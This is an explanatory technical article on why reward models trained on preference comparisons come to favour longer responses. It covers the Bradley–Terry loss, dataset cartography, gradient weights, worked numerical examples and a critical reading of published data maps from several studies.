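# Where reward models learn to prefer length: easy and ambiguous comparisons during training

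## How reward models are trained, and how comparisons are sorted into easy and hard

A reward model is a neural network that gives a single score to a response written by a language model. Developers train it on people's choices between responses, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reward models often give longer responses higher scores than those choices justify, which researchers call length bias, and language models trained on these scores tend to become wordier. The training data contain many thousands of choices, some obvious and some close to a coin toss. To correct the bias, developers need to know which choices cause it.

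### Comparisons and the training loss

Reward models are trained on comparisons. Each comparison consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled preferred and the other rejected. The label may come from a human rater, another AI model or an automatic check. Comparisons are popular because they are easy to make. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a rater may know which of two responses is better without knowing whether a response deserves a score of 7.3 or 8.1.

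Training needs a rule that connects scores to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If the reward model scores two responses to the same prompt $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that a rater prefers the first is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

The score of the preferred response minus the score of the rejected one is the reward difference. Training lowers the average, over all comparisons, of

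$$-\log \sigma(\text{reward difference}).$$

Suppose a reward model scores the preferred response 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The reward difference is 1.5, the predicted probability of the rater's choice is 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. Had the rater chosen the other response, the reward difference would be −1.5, the probability 0.18 and the loss 1.70. Equal scores give a probability of one half and a loss of 0.69. (How hard each comparison pushes on the model's weights depends on the slope of this curve.)

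The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same loss as 2.0 and 0.5. Zhao proves more generally that adding any constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves every predicted choice unchanged. A raw score of 2.0 therefore has no meaning by itself, and comparing raw scores across prompts is unreliable.

The formula also treats disagreement among raters as a small gap in quality. If 60% of raters would choose one response, the fitted reward difference is about 0.4. But a comparison records only which response won, so a 60–40 preference and a unanimous one can look identical in the data. Zhao adds that real labels also depend on the raters' fatigue, expertise and instructions, none of which the model represents.

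### Two measures of length

Length agreement is the share of comparisons in which the preferred response is the longer one. It describes the labels, so computing it doesn't require training a model. Length correlation describes a trained reward model. It is the correlation between the lengths and rewards of several responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. It is calculated within each prompt because some questions call for longer answers than others and the zero point of the rewards can shift from prompt to prompt.

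*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports length agreement for three datasets and the length correlation of a reward model trained on each, using eight responses per prompt for the correlation. Length agreement was 55.7% and the correlation 0.72 for WebGPT (human judgements of long answers to open questions), 59.6% and 0.55 for Stack (technical answers ranked by upvotes), and 63.1% and 0.67 for RLCD (synthetic dialogues in which a model was told to write a good and a bad reply). The reward model trained on WebGPT had the scores most strongly correlated with length, even though WebGPT's labels favoured the longer answer least often.

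The WebGPT labels alone would justify only a small preference for length. If a reward model's only input were which response is longer, and it gave that response a fixed lead in reward, its loss would be lowest when the predicted probability that the longer response wins equalled the length agreement. That lead is 0.23 for WebGPT and 0.54 for RLCD, both of which are small. Such a model would still show a high length correlation, because nothing else affects its scores. Length correlation measures how much of the variation in reward goes along with length, not how many points of reward an extra paragraph earns.

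A high correlation between length and reward doesn't prove that a reward model is mistaken. A longer response can contain more of what the reader wanted, and Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that length may be a legitimate thing to reward for that reason. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effects of length and content, using GPT-4 as the judge instead of a trained reward model. They divided the quality of a response into desirability (correctness, consistency, absence of toxicity) and information mass, the amount of information it holds. For this judge, at least, length helped when it added information. Detailed responses beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. But a response repeated three times had a win rate below 50% against the original, and responses padded with broad, unrelated detail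 also lost.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) define length bias in a way that takes this into account. Under their definition, a reward model can be sensitive to length as long as verbosity doesn't change how it ranks a correct answer against an incorrect one. For grade-school maths problems, they generated an incorrect answer (184 words on average), a concise correct answer (171 words) and a wordy version of the correct answer (477 words). They checked how often each reward model ranked each correct version above the incorrect one. An older reward model built on DeBERTa, a small language model, showed the classic bias toward length, performing at chance with the concise answers and much better with the wordy ones. Several newer reward models had the opposite bias and scored correct answers lower for being wordy. Their developers had curated the training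 data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected.

The classic bias therefore does not describe every current reward model well, and treating all length preference as error is also harmful. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, trace length bias to the false assumption that people always prefer longer responses. However, according to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), which cites their experiments, balancing the training data by length lowered not only the correlation between reward and length but also overall accuracy, and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favour the longer response.

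### Dataset cartography

Length agreement is an average over a whole dataset, and it cannot show which comparisons a reward model learned from. For that, researchers borrowed a method from text classification. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, trained a classifier for several passes over its data (epochs) and recorded, after each epoch, the probability it gave to the correct label of every training example. Write $p_e$ for that probability after epoch $e$, and $E$ for the number of epochs. Confidence is the mean,

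$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{E} \sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e,$$

and variability is the standard deviation,

$$\hat{\sigma} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E} \sum_{e=1}^{E} (p_e - \hat{\mu})^2}.$$

Correctness, a coarser statistic, is the fraction of epochs in which the classifier's top choice was the correct label. The assigned label always counts as correct, so a mislabelled example has low confidence if the classifier keeps choosing a different label.

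Swayamdipta and colleagues plot confidence against variability in what they call a data map, and name three regions on it. Easy-to-learn examples have high confidence and low variability; the classifier gets them right early and keeps getting them right. They were the majority in all four datasets they mapped. Hard-to-learn examples have low confidence and low variability; the classifier consistently gets them wrong. Ambiguous examples have high variability, whatever their confidence.

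One of the datasets, WinoGrande, consists of sentences with a blank that one of two nouns must fill. In an easy-to-learn example, a man buys roses instead of carnations because the ___ were more beautiful. In a hard-to-learn one, Amy's handwriting is meticulous and Cynthia's is sloppy because ___ was careless. The answer should be Cynthia, but the example is labelled Amy. Wrong labels turned out to be a common reason for the classifier's low confidence. When the researchers flipped the labels of 1% of WinoGrande, choosing easy examples, and trained again, the flipped examples moved to low confidence, with a smaller shift towards higher variability. They then used confidence alone to flag suspect labels in the original data and re-annotated a sample by hand. Of the flagged WinoGrande examples, 67% were mislabelled or unclear, compared with 13% of the unflagged ones.

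The paper's best-known result comes from training on one region at a time. The researchers used different criteria to select several subsets, each a third of WinoGrande, and trained a new RoBERTa-large model (a 2019 language model) on each. They tested each model on held-out WinoGrande sentences and on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a similar test that is out of distribution because it was collected independently.

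| Training data | Accuracy on WinoGrande | Accuracy out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Highest-confidence third | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Hard-to-learn third | 77.9% | 87.2% |
| Most ambiguous third | 78.7% | 87.6% |

Training on the most ambiguous third of the data gave better out-of-distribution results than training on the full dataset, while training on the highest-confidence third gave worse results than training on a random third on both tests. The gap between the ambiguous and hard-to-learn selections is 0.4 points, smaller than the spread between training runs (about 0.6 to 0.7 points). The experiment is therefore good evidence that models learn less from easy examples that transfers to new data, but weak evidence that ambiguous examples are better than hard ones. Similar gains appeared on the other datasets. On one built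 from SQuAD, a question-answering benchmark, the model trained on the ambiguous third scored 83.9% on adversarial questions, compared with 81.7% for the model trained on the full data.

The 2020 experiments measured accuracy and did not test which features the classifiers relied on, so they do not establish that easy examples are where a model picks up shortcuts. Length is a shortcut a reward model could pick up, but none of the experiments concerned length or preference labels.

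Swayamdipta and colleagues also give a reason to keep some easy examples. They trained a model on smaller and smaller selections of the most ambiguous WinoGrande examples. Training went well with a quarter of the dataset or more, but with 17% or less the model stayed at chance however often they restarted it. Random selections of similar sizes still worked, failing only at 1%. Replacing a tenth of the ambiguous 17% with easy examples made training work, and the resulting model scored higher on held-out WinoGrande sentences than the one trained on the random selection. Replacing more than a tenth lowered accuracy again. The model seems to need some easy examples to start learning, and the researchers left the best proportion as an open problem.

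Confidence appears to capture a stable property of an example. In *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022) measured difficulty differently, as the gain in log-probability of the correct label when a model is given the input rather than nothing. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, this measure tracked confidence closely. It also correlated above 0.8 between any two of the first five epochs, so examples that were easy at the start mostly stayed easy.

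### Four things called "ambiguous" or "hard"

To draw a data map of comparisons, Singhal and colleagues replaced the probability of the correct label with the reward difference. Confidence is then the mean reward difference over epochs, and variability is its standard deviation. People use the word "ambiguous" loosely when describing comparisons. It can mean that the reward difference swings from epoch to epoch, that it stays near zero, that it stays negative (a misranked comparison), or that human raters disagree. Each of the four invented comparisons below has only one of these properties.

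| Invented comparison | Reward difference in epochs 1 to 5 | Mean | Standard deviation | Raters who back the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why did my bread not rise? A short, correct diagnosis (preferred) against a long list of general causes | −1.5, 1.8, −0.9, 2.1, 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 5 of 5 |
| What is 347 × 86? "29,842" (preferred) against "29,742" | 0.1, −0.1, 0.0, 0.1, −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 5 of 5 |
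| When did the Titanic sink? "1912" (preferred) against three paragraphs that give 1913 | −1.8, −2.1, −2.2, −2.0, −1.9 | −2.0 | 0.1 | 5 of 5 |
| Write a wedding toast. Long and sentimental (preferred) against short and funny | 2.6, 2.9, 3.1, 3.2, 3.2 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 3 of 5 |

The bread comparison is ambiguous in the sense of the 2020 paper. Its mean and that of the multiplication comparison are both near zero, so a researcher who sorted comparisons by confidence alone would group the two together. But the reward model keeps changing its ranking of the bread responses, whereas it gives the multiplication responses similar scores. Those responses have the same form and length, so a model that cannot do the multiplication cannot tell them apart, though raters with a calculator easily can.

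High variability is harder to interpret when it is measured on reward differences, because they have no upper limit, unlike probabilities, which stop at 1. A comparison whose reward difference rises through 2, 4, 6, 7 and 8 has a standard deviation of 2.2, well above that of the bread comparison, even though the model never ranks it wrongly. Converted to probabilities, the same values rise from 0.88 to 0.9997, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. Checking whether the reward difference changes sign distinguishes the two cases.

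In the Titanic comparison, the reward model ranks the rejected response higher in every epoch, by a wide gap. Here the label is right and the model is wrong, perhaps because it has learned to reward length. But a mislabelled comparison that the model ranks correctly could produce the same numbers. Low confidence shows that the model and the label disagree, and someone has to read the responses to find out which is wrong.

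The wedding toast is an easy comparison for the reward model, but people disagree about it. Model confidence and human agreement usually diverge less than this. SNLI has five annotations for each example in its development set, and Swayamdipta and colleagues found that annotators agreed more on examples where the classifier was more confident. The variability of that confidence during training added little to the prediction of agreement once confidence was known. This was a tendency in a classification task, however, and the classifier saw only the majority label. A reward model can also learn a confident ranking from a 3–2 vote, especially where a visible feature such as length matches the majority's preference. Dropping the comparisons on which raters split would remove the toast and keep the multiplication, while dropping those with a reward difference near zero would do the reverse.

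## How the training loss shares out learning between easy and ambiguous comparisons

Training adjusts a reward model's parameters slightly after each batch of comparisons, and some comparisons change them more than others. The loss, −log σ(reward difference), determines how much each comparison affects them at each point in training.

### The gradient weight

Write $\Delta$ for the reward difference of one comparison and $\theta$ for the model's parameters. The slope of the loss is

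$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \Delta}\bigl[-\log \sigma(\Delta)\bigr] = -(1 - \sigma(\Delta)) = -\sigma(-\Delta).$$

By the chain rule, gradient descent on this comparison moves the parameters in proportion to

$$\sigma(-\Delta)\,\nabla_\theta \Delta.$$

The first factor, the gradient weight, equals the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong response. The second factor, $\nabla_\theta \Delta$, is the direction in parameter space that raises the reward difference fastest.

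| Reward difference | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient weight | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.007 |

If a new reward model scores all responses about equally, every comparison starts with a weight near 1/2. The weight then falls towards 0 for comparisons that the model fits and rises towards a maximum of 1 for those it misranks. Among the four invented comparisons above, the wedding toast has a weight of 0.07 after the first epoch and 0.04 after the fifth. The Titanic comparison stays near 0.88 and the multiplication near 0.50. The bread comparison swings between 0.11 and 0.82 as the model reverses its ranking of the two responses.

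How much a comparison influences training depends on its gradient weight, how far the parameters move per unit of weight, and whether different comparisons move them in the same direction. Easy comparisons lose most of their weight once the model has fitted them, so they would matter least if weight were the only factor.

Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, studied how far they move. Most reward models compute the score with a linear layer on top of the language model's final representation of the response, a vector $h$. For that layer, the size of the update is exactly

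$$\sigma(-\Delta)\,\lVert h_{\text{preferred}} - h_{\text{rejected}} \rVert.$$

For the rest of the network, a similar expression gives an upper bound on the size of the update, provided that the network is smooth enough. Two responses with nearly identical representations therefore produce a small update even when the model ranks them wrongly. This probably applies to the multiplication comparison, because its responses differ by one digit. Xie and colleagues grouped comparisons with almost equal reward differences and found that, within each group, updates were larger when the representations were further apart. On RewardBench, a test set for reward models, reasoning comparisons had the smallest distances and the smallest updates.

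Their remedy, NormBT, divides each comparison's loss by the distance between its two responses, relative to a running average. Accuracy on reasoning comparisons rose in all four combinations of model and training data they tried, for example from 75.4% to 80.7% for a reward model built on Gemma 2B. They did not measure length. A paragraph and a one-line answer may well lie further apart than two paragraphs. If so, comparisons with a large length gap would also get larger updates without NormBT, but this is a guess.

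### A worked example

The direction of the updates matters more for length, and an invented example shows why. Suppose an ordinary reward model ranks 200 of 1,000 comparisons as labelled, by a wide gap, and gives the other 800 reward differences near zero. The 200 are easy, and the 800 are ambiguous in the near-zero sense. The longer response wins 180 of the easy comparisons and 416 of the ambiguous ones. Length agreement is therefore 90% among the easy comparisons, 52% among the ambiguous ones and 59.6% overall, the same overall figure as in the Stack data. The lopsided split imitates a pattern Singhal and colleagues found in real preference data.

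Now train the length-only model described above on the same comparisons. Call the fixed lead that it gives to the longer response the length weight, $w$. The reward difference is $w$ when the longer response won and $-w$ when the shorter one did. For a group of $n$ comparisons with length agreement $p$, the total push on $w$ is

$$np\,\sigma(-w) - n(1-p)\,\sigma(w) = n\,(p - \sigma(w)).$$

A positive push raises the length weight $w$. Each group pushes $w$ toward the value at which the model's predicted chance that the longer response wins, $\sigma(w)$, equals the group's own length agreement.

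| Length weight | Push from the 200 easy | Push from the 800 ambiguous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | +80 | +16 | +96 |
| 0.08 | +76 | 0 | +76 |
| 0.39 (end) | +60.8 | −60.8 | 0 |

At the start of training, every comparison has the same gradient weight of 1/2, yet the easy fifth of the data supplies 80 of the 96 units of net push, or 83%. Among the ambiguous comparisons, longer winners push up by 208 units and shorter winners push down by 192, so nearly all of their push cancels. The easy comparisons push up by 90 and down by only 10. On average, an easy comparison contributes 20 times as much net push as an ambiguous one, purely because the easy ones push more consistently in the same direction.

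The ambiguous comparisons support length only until $w$ reaches 0.08, a fifth of the way. From there the easy comparisons drive the length weight up against growing resistance, and training stops where the two groups balance. Because reward-model training is logistic regression on reward differences, as Zhao points out, the balance is the log-odds of the pooled counts:

$$w = \ln\frac{596}{404} \approx 0.39.$$

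The model would reach $\ln(180/20) \approx 2.20$ if trained on the easy comparisons alone, and $\ln(416/384) \approx 0.08$ if trained on the ambiguous ones alone. The pooled value gives the longer response a 59.6% chance of winning in every comparison, which is too low for the easy comparisons and too high for the ambiguous ones. The easy comparisons therefore teach the model to prefer length on the ambiguous ones more than their labels justify.

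### Remedies in the same example

Developers who want to change the length weight can drop comparisons, count some more than others, or add a loss margin. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, give the usual form of the loss with a margin $m$:

$$-\log \sigma(\text{reward difference} - m).$$

With a margin $m$ in the loss, the gradient weight becomes $\sigma(m - \Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the reward difference. If the margin is 1, a comparison with no reward difference has a weight of 0.73 instead of 0.50, and the weight falls to 0.50 only when the difference reaches 1. The model therefore keeps learning from comparisons that would otherwise contribute little to the gradient.

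| Change to the training | Fitted length weight | Predicted chance that the longer response wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 59.6% |
| Drop the easy comparisons | 0.08 | 52.0% |
| Count the easy comparisons half | 0.25 | 56.2% |
| Loss margin of 1 on the easy comparisons | 0.56 | 63.6% |
| Count the easy comparisons double | 0.60 | 64.7% |
| Drop the ambiguous comparisons | 2.20 | 90.0% |

Counting the easy comparisons half replaces their 180 and 20 with 90 and 10, so the fit is $\ln(506/394) \approx 0.25$. The margin has no such shortcut. With a margin of 1 on all 200 easy comparisons, including the 20 that the shorter response won, the total push is zero when

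$$180\,\sigma(1-w) - 20\,\sigma(1+w) + 416 - 800\,\sigma(w) = 0,$$

and solving this numerically gives 0.56.

Several methods give strong preferences a larger margin or more weight. Chittepu and colleagues describe one loss that multiplies each comparison's term by its preference strength, which amounts to sampling strong preferences more often. If strong preferences are also the easy ones, and length agreement is highest among them, the example implies that such methods will strengthen a preference for length. It implies the same for a common kind of data cleaning, discarding comparisons that the model cannot settle. In the example, these comparisons keep the length weight low, and removing them raises it from 0.39 to 2.20. Experiments are needed to tell whether real reward models respond this way, since either assumption could be false.

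### What the example leaves out

A model whose only input is length can learn only about length from an easy comparison. In real data, easy comparisons also carry the clearest signal about quality, because one response answers the question and the other doesn't. Dropping them would lower the length weight in the table to 0.08 but remove much of that signal.

Suppose that the model in the example also takes quality as an input, and that quality identifies the preferred response in all 200 easy comparisons but gives no information about the ambiguous ones. The first push on the quality weight is 100, against 96 on the length weight, so at first the model learns both at about the same speed. As the quality weight grows, quality alone becomes enough to predict the easy comparisons. Their reward differences rise and their gradient weights shrink, so they push the length weight up less. The best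 length weight is 0.25 when the quality weight is 1, and 0.11 when it is 3. As the quality weight grows further, the best length weight approaches 0.08, its value for the ambiguous comparisons alone.

So easy comparisons need not leave a lasting length bias, but they do when the model can't detect quality as easily as length, or when training ends before the model relies mainly on quality. Real reward models have thousands of features, and quality is rarely one of the simplest. Neural networks tend to learn the most easily detected features first. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports this tendency, known as simplicity bias, in GPT-2, an early language model. The invented quality feature is also perfect. A real one would sometimes favor the rejected response, so easy comparisons would never completely stop influencing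 training.

### Which preferences a model learns first

Most theory about the order of learning concerns direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO defines the reward of a response as

$$\beta \log \frac{\text{probability under the trained model}}{\text{probability under the original model}},$$

where $\beta$ is a constant, and then uses the same logistic loss. The gradient weight is therefore the same too.

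Im and Li (2024), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, asked which behaviours DPO learns fastest. They used a dataset of personality traits and beliefs from the AI developer Anthropic, with 500 statements that fit each trait and 500 that don't. The prompt asks the model whether it would say the statement, and the preferred response is "Yes" for statements that fit and "No" for the rest. Preference distinguishability is the distance $D$ between the average embeddings of the two sets of statements, the embedding being the model's final internal vector for a prompt. When DPO trains only the last layer, and the embeddings are not too spread out, Im and Li prove that the parameters move by at most

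$$\frac{6\,\beta' \eta\, t\, D}{\sqrt{d}}$$

after $t$ steps, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $d$ the number of dimensions and $\beta'$ a rescaled $\beta$.

This is an upper limit, so by itself it doesn't prove that distinguishable behaviours are learned faster. A second theorem comes closer to proving this by guaranteeing that the model's decision boundary turns towards the line between the two averages at a rate at least proportional to $D$, but it requires the spread within each set to be much smaller. The experiments are consistent with both theorems. Across five behaviours, the loss fell faster for more distinguishable behaviours, including when Im and Li trained all the parameters of Llama-2-7B, a 2023 language model, and again with Mistral-7B.

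Im and Li calculate the first update exactly for several behaviours trained together. Let $b_i$ be the difference between the two average embeddings for behaviour $i$. At the start all gradient weights are 1/2, so the update is proportional to the plain average $\bar b$ of the $b_i$, and its benefit to behaviour $i$ is proportional to $\bar b \cdot b_i$. A behaviour gains more if its own difference is large or points the same way as the others'. The same arithmetic applies to the worked example, where the easy comparisons have a large and consistent length difference when averaged over the group and the ambiguous ones have almost none. When Im and Li trained pairs of behaviours together, the behaviour with the higher predicted priority was learned faster, and its lead was bigger where the predicted gap was bigger.

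These results support the claim that models learn clear-cut preferences first. Every response in the experiments is "Yes" or "No", so the results are not evidence about length. The experiments also compare whole behaviours, sorted by embeddings, whereas a data map sorts single comparisons by how training went. Im and Li caution that the findings may not apply to methods other than DPO.

A follow-up by the same researchers describes how one comparison affects another. In *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO* (Im and Li, 2024), the reward difference $r_j$ of comparison $j$ changes at a rate proportional to

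$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma(-r_i)\, C_{ij},$$

where $N$ is the number of comparisons. $C_{ij}$ is large when comparisons $i$ and $j$ have similar embeddings and the same preferred and rejected responses, and zero when they have nothing in common. With the embeddings fixed, only the gradient weights change during training. Easy comparisons can thus raise the reward differences of ambiguous ones that resemble them, and lower those of ambiguous ones whose labels point the other way.

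The guarantees in that paper assume single-token responses and embeddings that form tidy clusters, one pair for each concept. They cover only early training, until the reward differences lie between about 0.03 and 1.1, when the gradient weights are still between 0.49 and 0.25. The theory therefore describes the period when easy comparisons have most of their influence, but not what happens after that influence fades.

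### Later theory on spurious features

More recent work deals with length bias directly, though still for DPO and simplified models. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyses log-linear policies, in which the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. Some features are core, meaning they determine the preference, and others are spurious. The model comes to rely on spurious features through two channels. For length, these are that preferred responses are longer on average, and that length correlates with core features and so inherits some of their predictive power.

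Both channels appear in the worked example. If each comparison scores +1 when the longer response won and −1 when the shorter one did, the average is 0.192. The easy comparisons contribute 0.16 of that, the same 83% as before. The second channel appears once quality is included, because the better response is also the longer one in 180 of the 200 easy comparisons. Neither channel depends on the amount of data, so ten thousand comparisons in the same proportions would still give a length weight of 0.39.

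The proposed remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ only in spurious features, with each response labelled the winner half the time. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the model's rewards for the two responses differ by $m$, the tie's gradient on the spurious weights is proportional to $\tanh(m/2)$. The gradient is zero when the rewards are equal and grows in size as they move apart. In the worked example, adding 200 tied pairs that differ only in length would lower the length weight from 0.39 to $\ln(696/504) \approx 0.32$.

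Of the 800 ambiguous comparisons, 768 are split evenly between longer and shorter winners, and they already have exactly the same effect as ties on a model whose only input is length. But in a real ambiguous comparison, one response may be better in a way that the model can't yet detect, and treating the comparison as a tie would teach the model to ignore the difference.

A tie helps only where the model falsely prefers one of the two responses, so Moya and colleagues select the ties with the largest reward differences in either direction. They tested this on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, with a hotel-recommendation task in which seven irrelevant details accompanied the better hotel during training and the worse one in the test. Adding 500 selected ties gave 92.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ones. In a second task, where the irrelevant feature was the number of emojis,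 accuracy was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones. The researchers could construct exact ties in both tasks. Neither task tested length, which is harder to isolate because it is difficult to lengthen a response without changing its quality.

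## The 2023 maps of three preference datasets

The worked example assumed that length agreement is much higher among easy comparisons than among ambiguous ones. Singhal and colleagues found this pattern for the reward models they trained when they drew data maps of WebGPT, Stack and RLCD, and they suspected that a small set of easy comparisons caused the length bias. The pattern doesn't establish that cause, because any reward model that scores by length would produce it, whichever comparisons it learned from.

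### How the researchers drew the maps

All the reward models started from LLaMA-7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023. The three datasets differ in size, response length and the source of their labels.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Training comparisons | Mean response length (tokens) | Length agreement | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Length correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
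| WebGPT | Human raters | 18,000 | 169 | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | Upvotes | 100,000 | 236 | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | Prompts for good and bad replies | 40,000 | 45 | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

The accuracies and length correlations come from reward models trained for one or two epochs, until accuracy on held-out comparisons stopped rising. For the maps, Singhal and colleagues trained for five epochs and recorded the reward difference of every comparison at each epoch. They discarded the first epoch as too noisy and averaged the other four to get each comparison's confidence.

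They then sorted the comparisons into bins by confidence and calculated length agreement in each bin. Accuracy on held-out comparisons had not fallen much by the fifth epoch, so the models used to make the maps probably resemble the ones in the table.

### Length agreement rises with confidence

On all three datasets, length agreement rose steadily with confidence. In the bins with a large positive mean reward difference, the longer response had usually won, as in the invented wedding-toast comparison. In the bins with a large negative mean, the shorter response had usually won but the model kept ranking the longer one higher, as in the Titanic comparison. The pattern was strongest on WebGPT, the dataset whose labels favour the longer response least.

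Few comparisons lay at either extreme. For most, the reward difference stayed near zero from epoch to epoch, so they were ambiguous in the same way as the multiplication comparison and did not swing back and forth like the bread comparison. This is very different from the 2020 maps of classification data, where most examples were easy.

It also explains how a steep slope can coexist with an overall length agreement of only 55.7%. Suppose 10% of the WebGPT comparisons were confidently correct, with a length agreement of 90%, and another 5% were confidently wrong, with a length agreement of 10% (the 10% and 5% shares are invented). The remaining 85% would need a length agreement of 54.4% to bring the average to 55.7%.

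Singhal and colleagues interpret the cluster near zero as a sign that reward models have trouble learning from most of the data. That may be right, but small reward differences also minimize the training loss when labels are hard to predict. If a model ranked 61.5% of comparisons correctly and gave every comparison a reward difference of the same size, its loss would be lowest at a difference of $\ln(0.615/0.385) \approx 0.47$. At RLCD's accuracy of 80%, the figure would be 1.39. Even a perfectly good model might give some of the WebGPT comparisons a reward difference near zero, because other raters might have chosen differently.

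The accuracies suggest that the WebGPT model learned little besides length. It is only 5.8 points more accurate than always picking the longer response, compared with gaps of 10.4 points on Stack and 16.9 on RLCD. The researchers hypothesize that a strong length bias is a symptom of failing to find clear features in most of the data. WebGPT fits this hypothesis better than RLCD, whose reward model improves on the length rule the most but still has a length correlation of 0.67, not far below WebGPT's.

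### The upward tilt

The full maps plot each comparison's variability against its confidence. The Stack and RLCD maps have what Singhal and colleagues call an "upward tilt", meaning that comparisons with high variability tend to have positive mean reward differences. The WebGPT map has no tilt and is roughly symmetrical about zero, and its comparisons cluster most tightly at low variability. The researchers take the tilt as a sign that Stack and RLCD offer more features besides length, and they take its absence on WebGPT as support for their hypothesis.

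But high variability need not mean indecision when it is measured on reward differences, and this could produce a tilt by itself. Suppose that every reward difference grows by the same factor as training goes on, so that comparison $i$ has a reward difference of $a_i g_e$ at epoch $e$. If $\bar g$ is the mean of $g_e$ over the recorded epochs and $s$ its standard deviation, then

$$\text{confidence} = a_i\,\bar g, \qquad \text{variability} = |a_i|\,s.$$

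Every comparison then lies on one of two straight arms that spread out from zero. The model ranks the comparisons on the upper arm correctly and misranks those on the lower arm.

On this simplified account, the map tilts upwards whenever the model ranks more comparisons correctly than wrongly. The tilt should therefore be weakest for WebGPT, where accuracy is lowest. Real reward differences don't all grow at the same rate, so the published maps may contain more information than this account suggests. But the tilt could largely reflect accuracy, in which case it adds little independent evidence about length.

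### A larger model and a different objective

In the original October 2023 version of their paper, Singhal and colleagues warned that their findings might not apply to larger models or to objectives such as harmlessness. The version they presented at the 2024 COLM conference includes a small experiment on each.

To test the effect of size, they trained reward models on LLaMA-2 13B, which has almost twice as many parameters. Accuracy improved only slightly, in one setting from 80% to 81.2%, so model size did not seem to be the main obstacle. They report only accuracy for these models, not length correlations or maps. A reward model can gain a point of accuracy while relying on length much more or much less than before, so this test provides little evidence about length bias in larger models.

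Singhal and colleagues also trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness data and found a length correlation of about −0.3. They expected a negative correlation, since short responses such as refusals are often the harmless ones. The model's accuracy was 68%, between those for WebGPT and Stack, so the dataset was about as difficult as the others. Hard-to-learn data therefore don't always make reward models prefer longer responses. The direction of the preference depends on the labels, and perhaps on what the model learned before it saw them. The researchers give neither a map nor the length agreement for this dataset, so it is unclear whether its easy comparisons favour the shorter response.

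### How the conclusion changed between versions

The two versions report the same maps but draw somewhat different conclusions. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues inferred from the many examples near zero that "most features are instead learned on the set of 'easy' examples". In 2024, they wrote only that the few high-confidence examples "may have a disproportionate effect on training", and that reward models may rely too much on them.

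The 2023 version also calls the confident errors "hard" examples, which the 2024 version changes to "strong negative predictions". The new wording is better because people may find a comparison easy even when the reward model misranks it, as with the Titanic comparison.

The abstract changed in the opposite direction. The 2023 version did not mention training dynamics, but the 2024 version names reward models as the dominant source of length bias and cites training dynamics as evidence that length biases in the data easily influence them. Saying that reward models are easily influenced is a weaker claim than saying that easy comparisons caused the bias, and the paper's other experiments also support the weaker claim.

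### Why the pattern does not identify the cause

The length-only model shows the published pattern in its most extreme form. Because it scores responses by length alone, length agreement is 100% among the comparisons it ranks correctly and 0% among those it gets wrong.

A map of this model can't show which comparisons the model learned from. In the worked example, 200 easy comparisons out of 1,000 supplied 83% of the initial push on the length weight. A second dataset of the same size could have no easy group, with length agreement of 59.6% throughout, so that no fifth of the data matters more than any other. Training on either dataset gives a length weight of 0.39 and the same map, with 596 comparisons at a reward difference of +0.39, all won by the longer response, and 404 at −0.39, all won by the shorter one.

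Real reward models use other features as well, so the published plots show a slope instead of a step. The length correlation is enough to predict roughly how steep the slope will be. Take two responses to the same prompt, and suppose that the gaps between them in reward and in length follow a joint normal distribution with mean zero and correlation $\rho$. Let a coin toss decide which response gets the "preferred" label. Among comparisons with a reward difference of $k$ standard deviations, the expected length agreement is

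$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\rho\,k}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two responses come independently from the same source, $\rho$ equals the length correlation, which gives these calculated values:

| Length correlation | $k = -2$ | $k = -1$ | $k = 0$ | $k = 1$ | $k = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 (as on Stack) | 9% | 26% | 50% | 74% | 91% |
| 0.67 (as on RLCD) | 4% | 18% | 50% | 82% | 96% |
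| 0.72 (as on WebGPT) | 2% | 15% | 50% | 85% | 98% |

WebGPT has the steepest slope, as it did in the published plots. But the labels in this calculation are random, so these comparisons could not have taught a model to prefer length. The slope would also appear if someone ran the trained model on new comparisons. It reflects the length correlation but doesn't show where that correlation came from.

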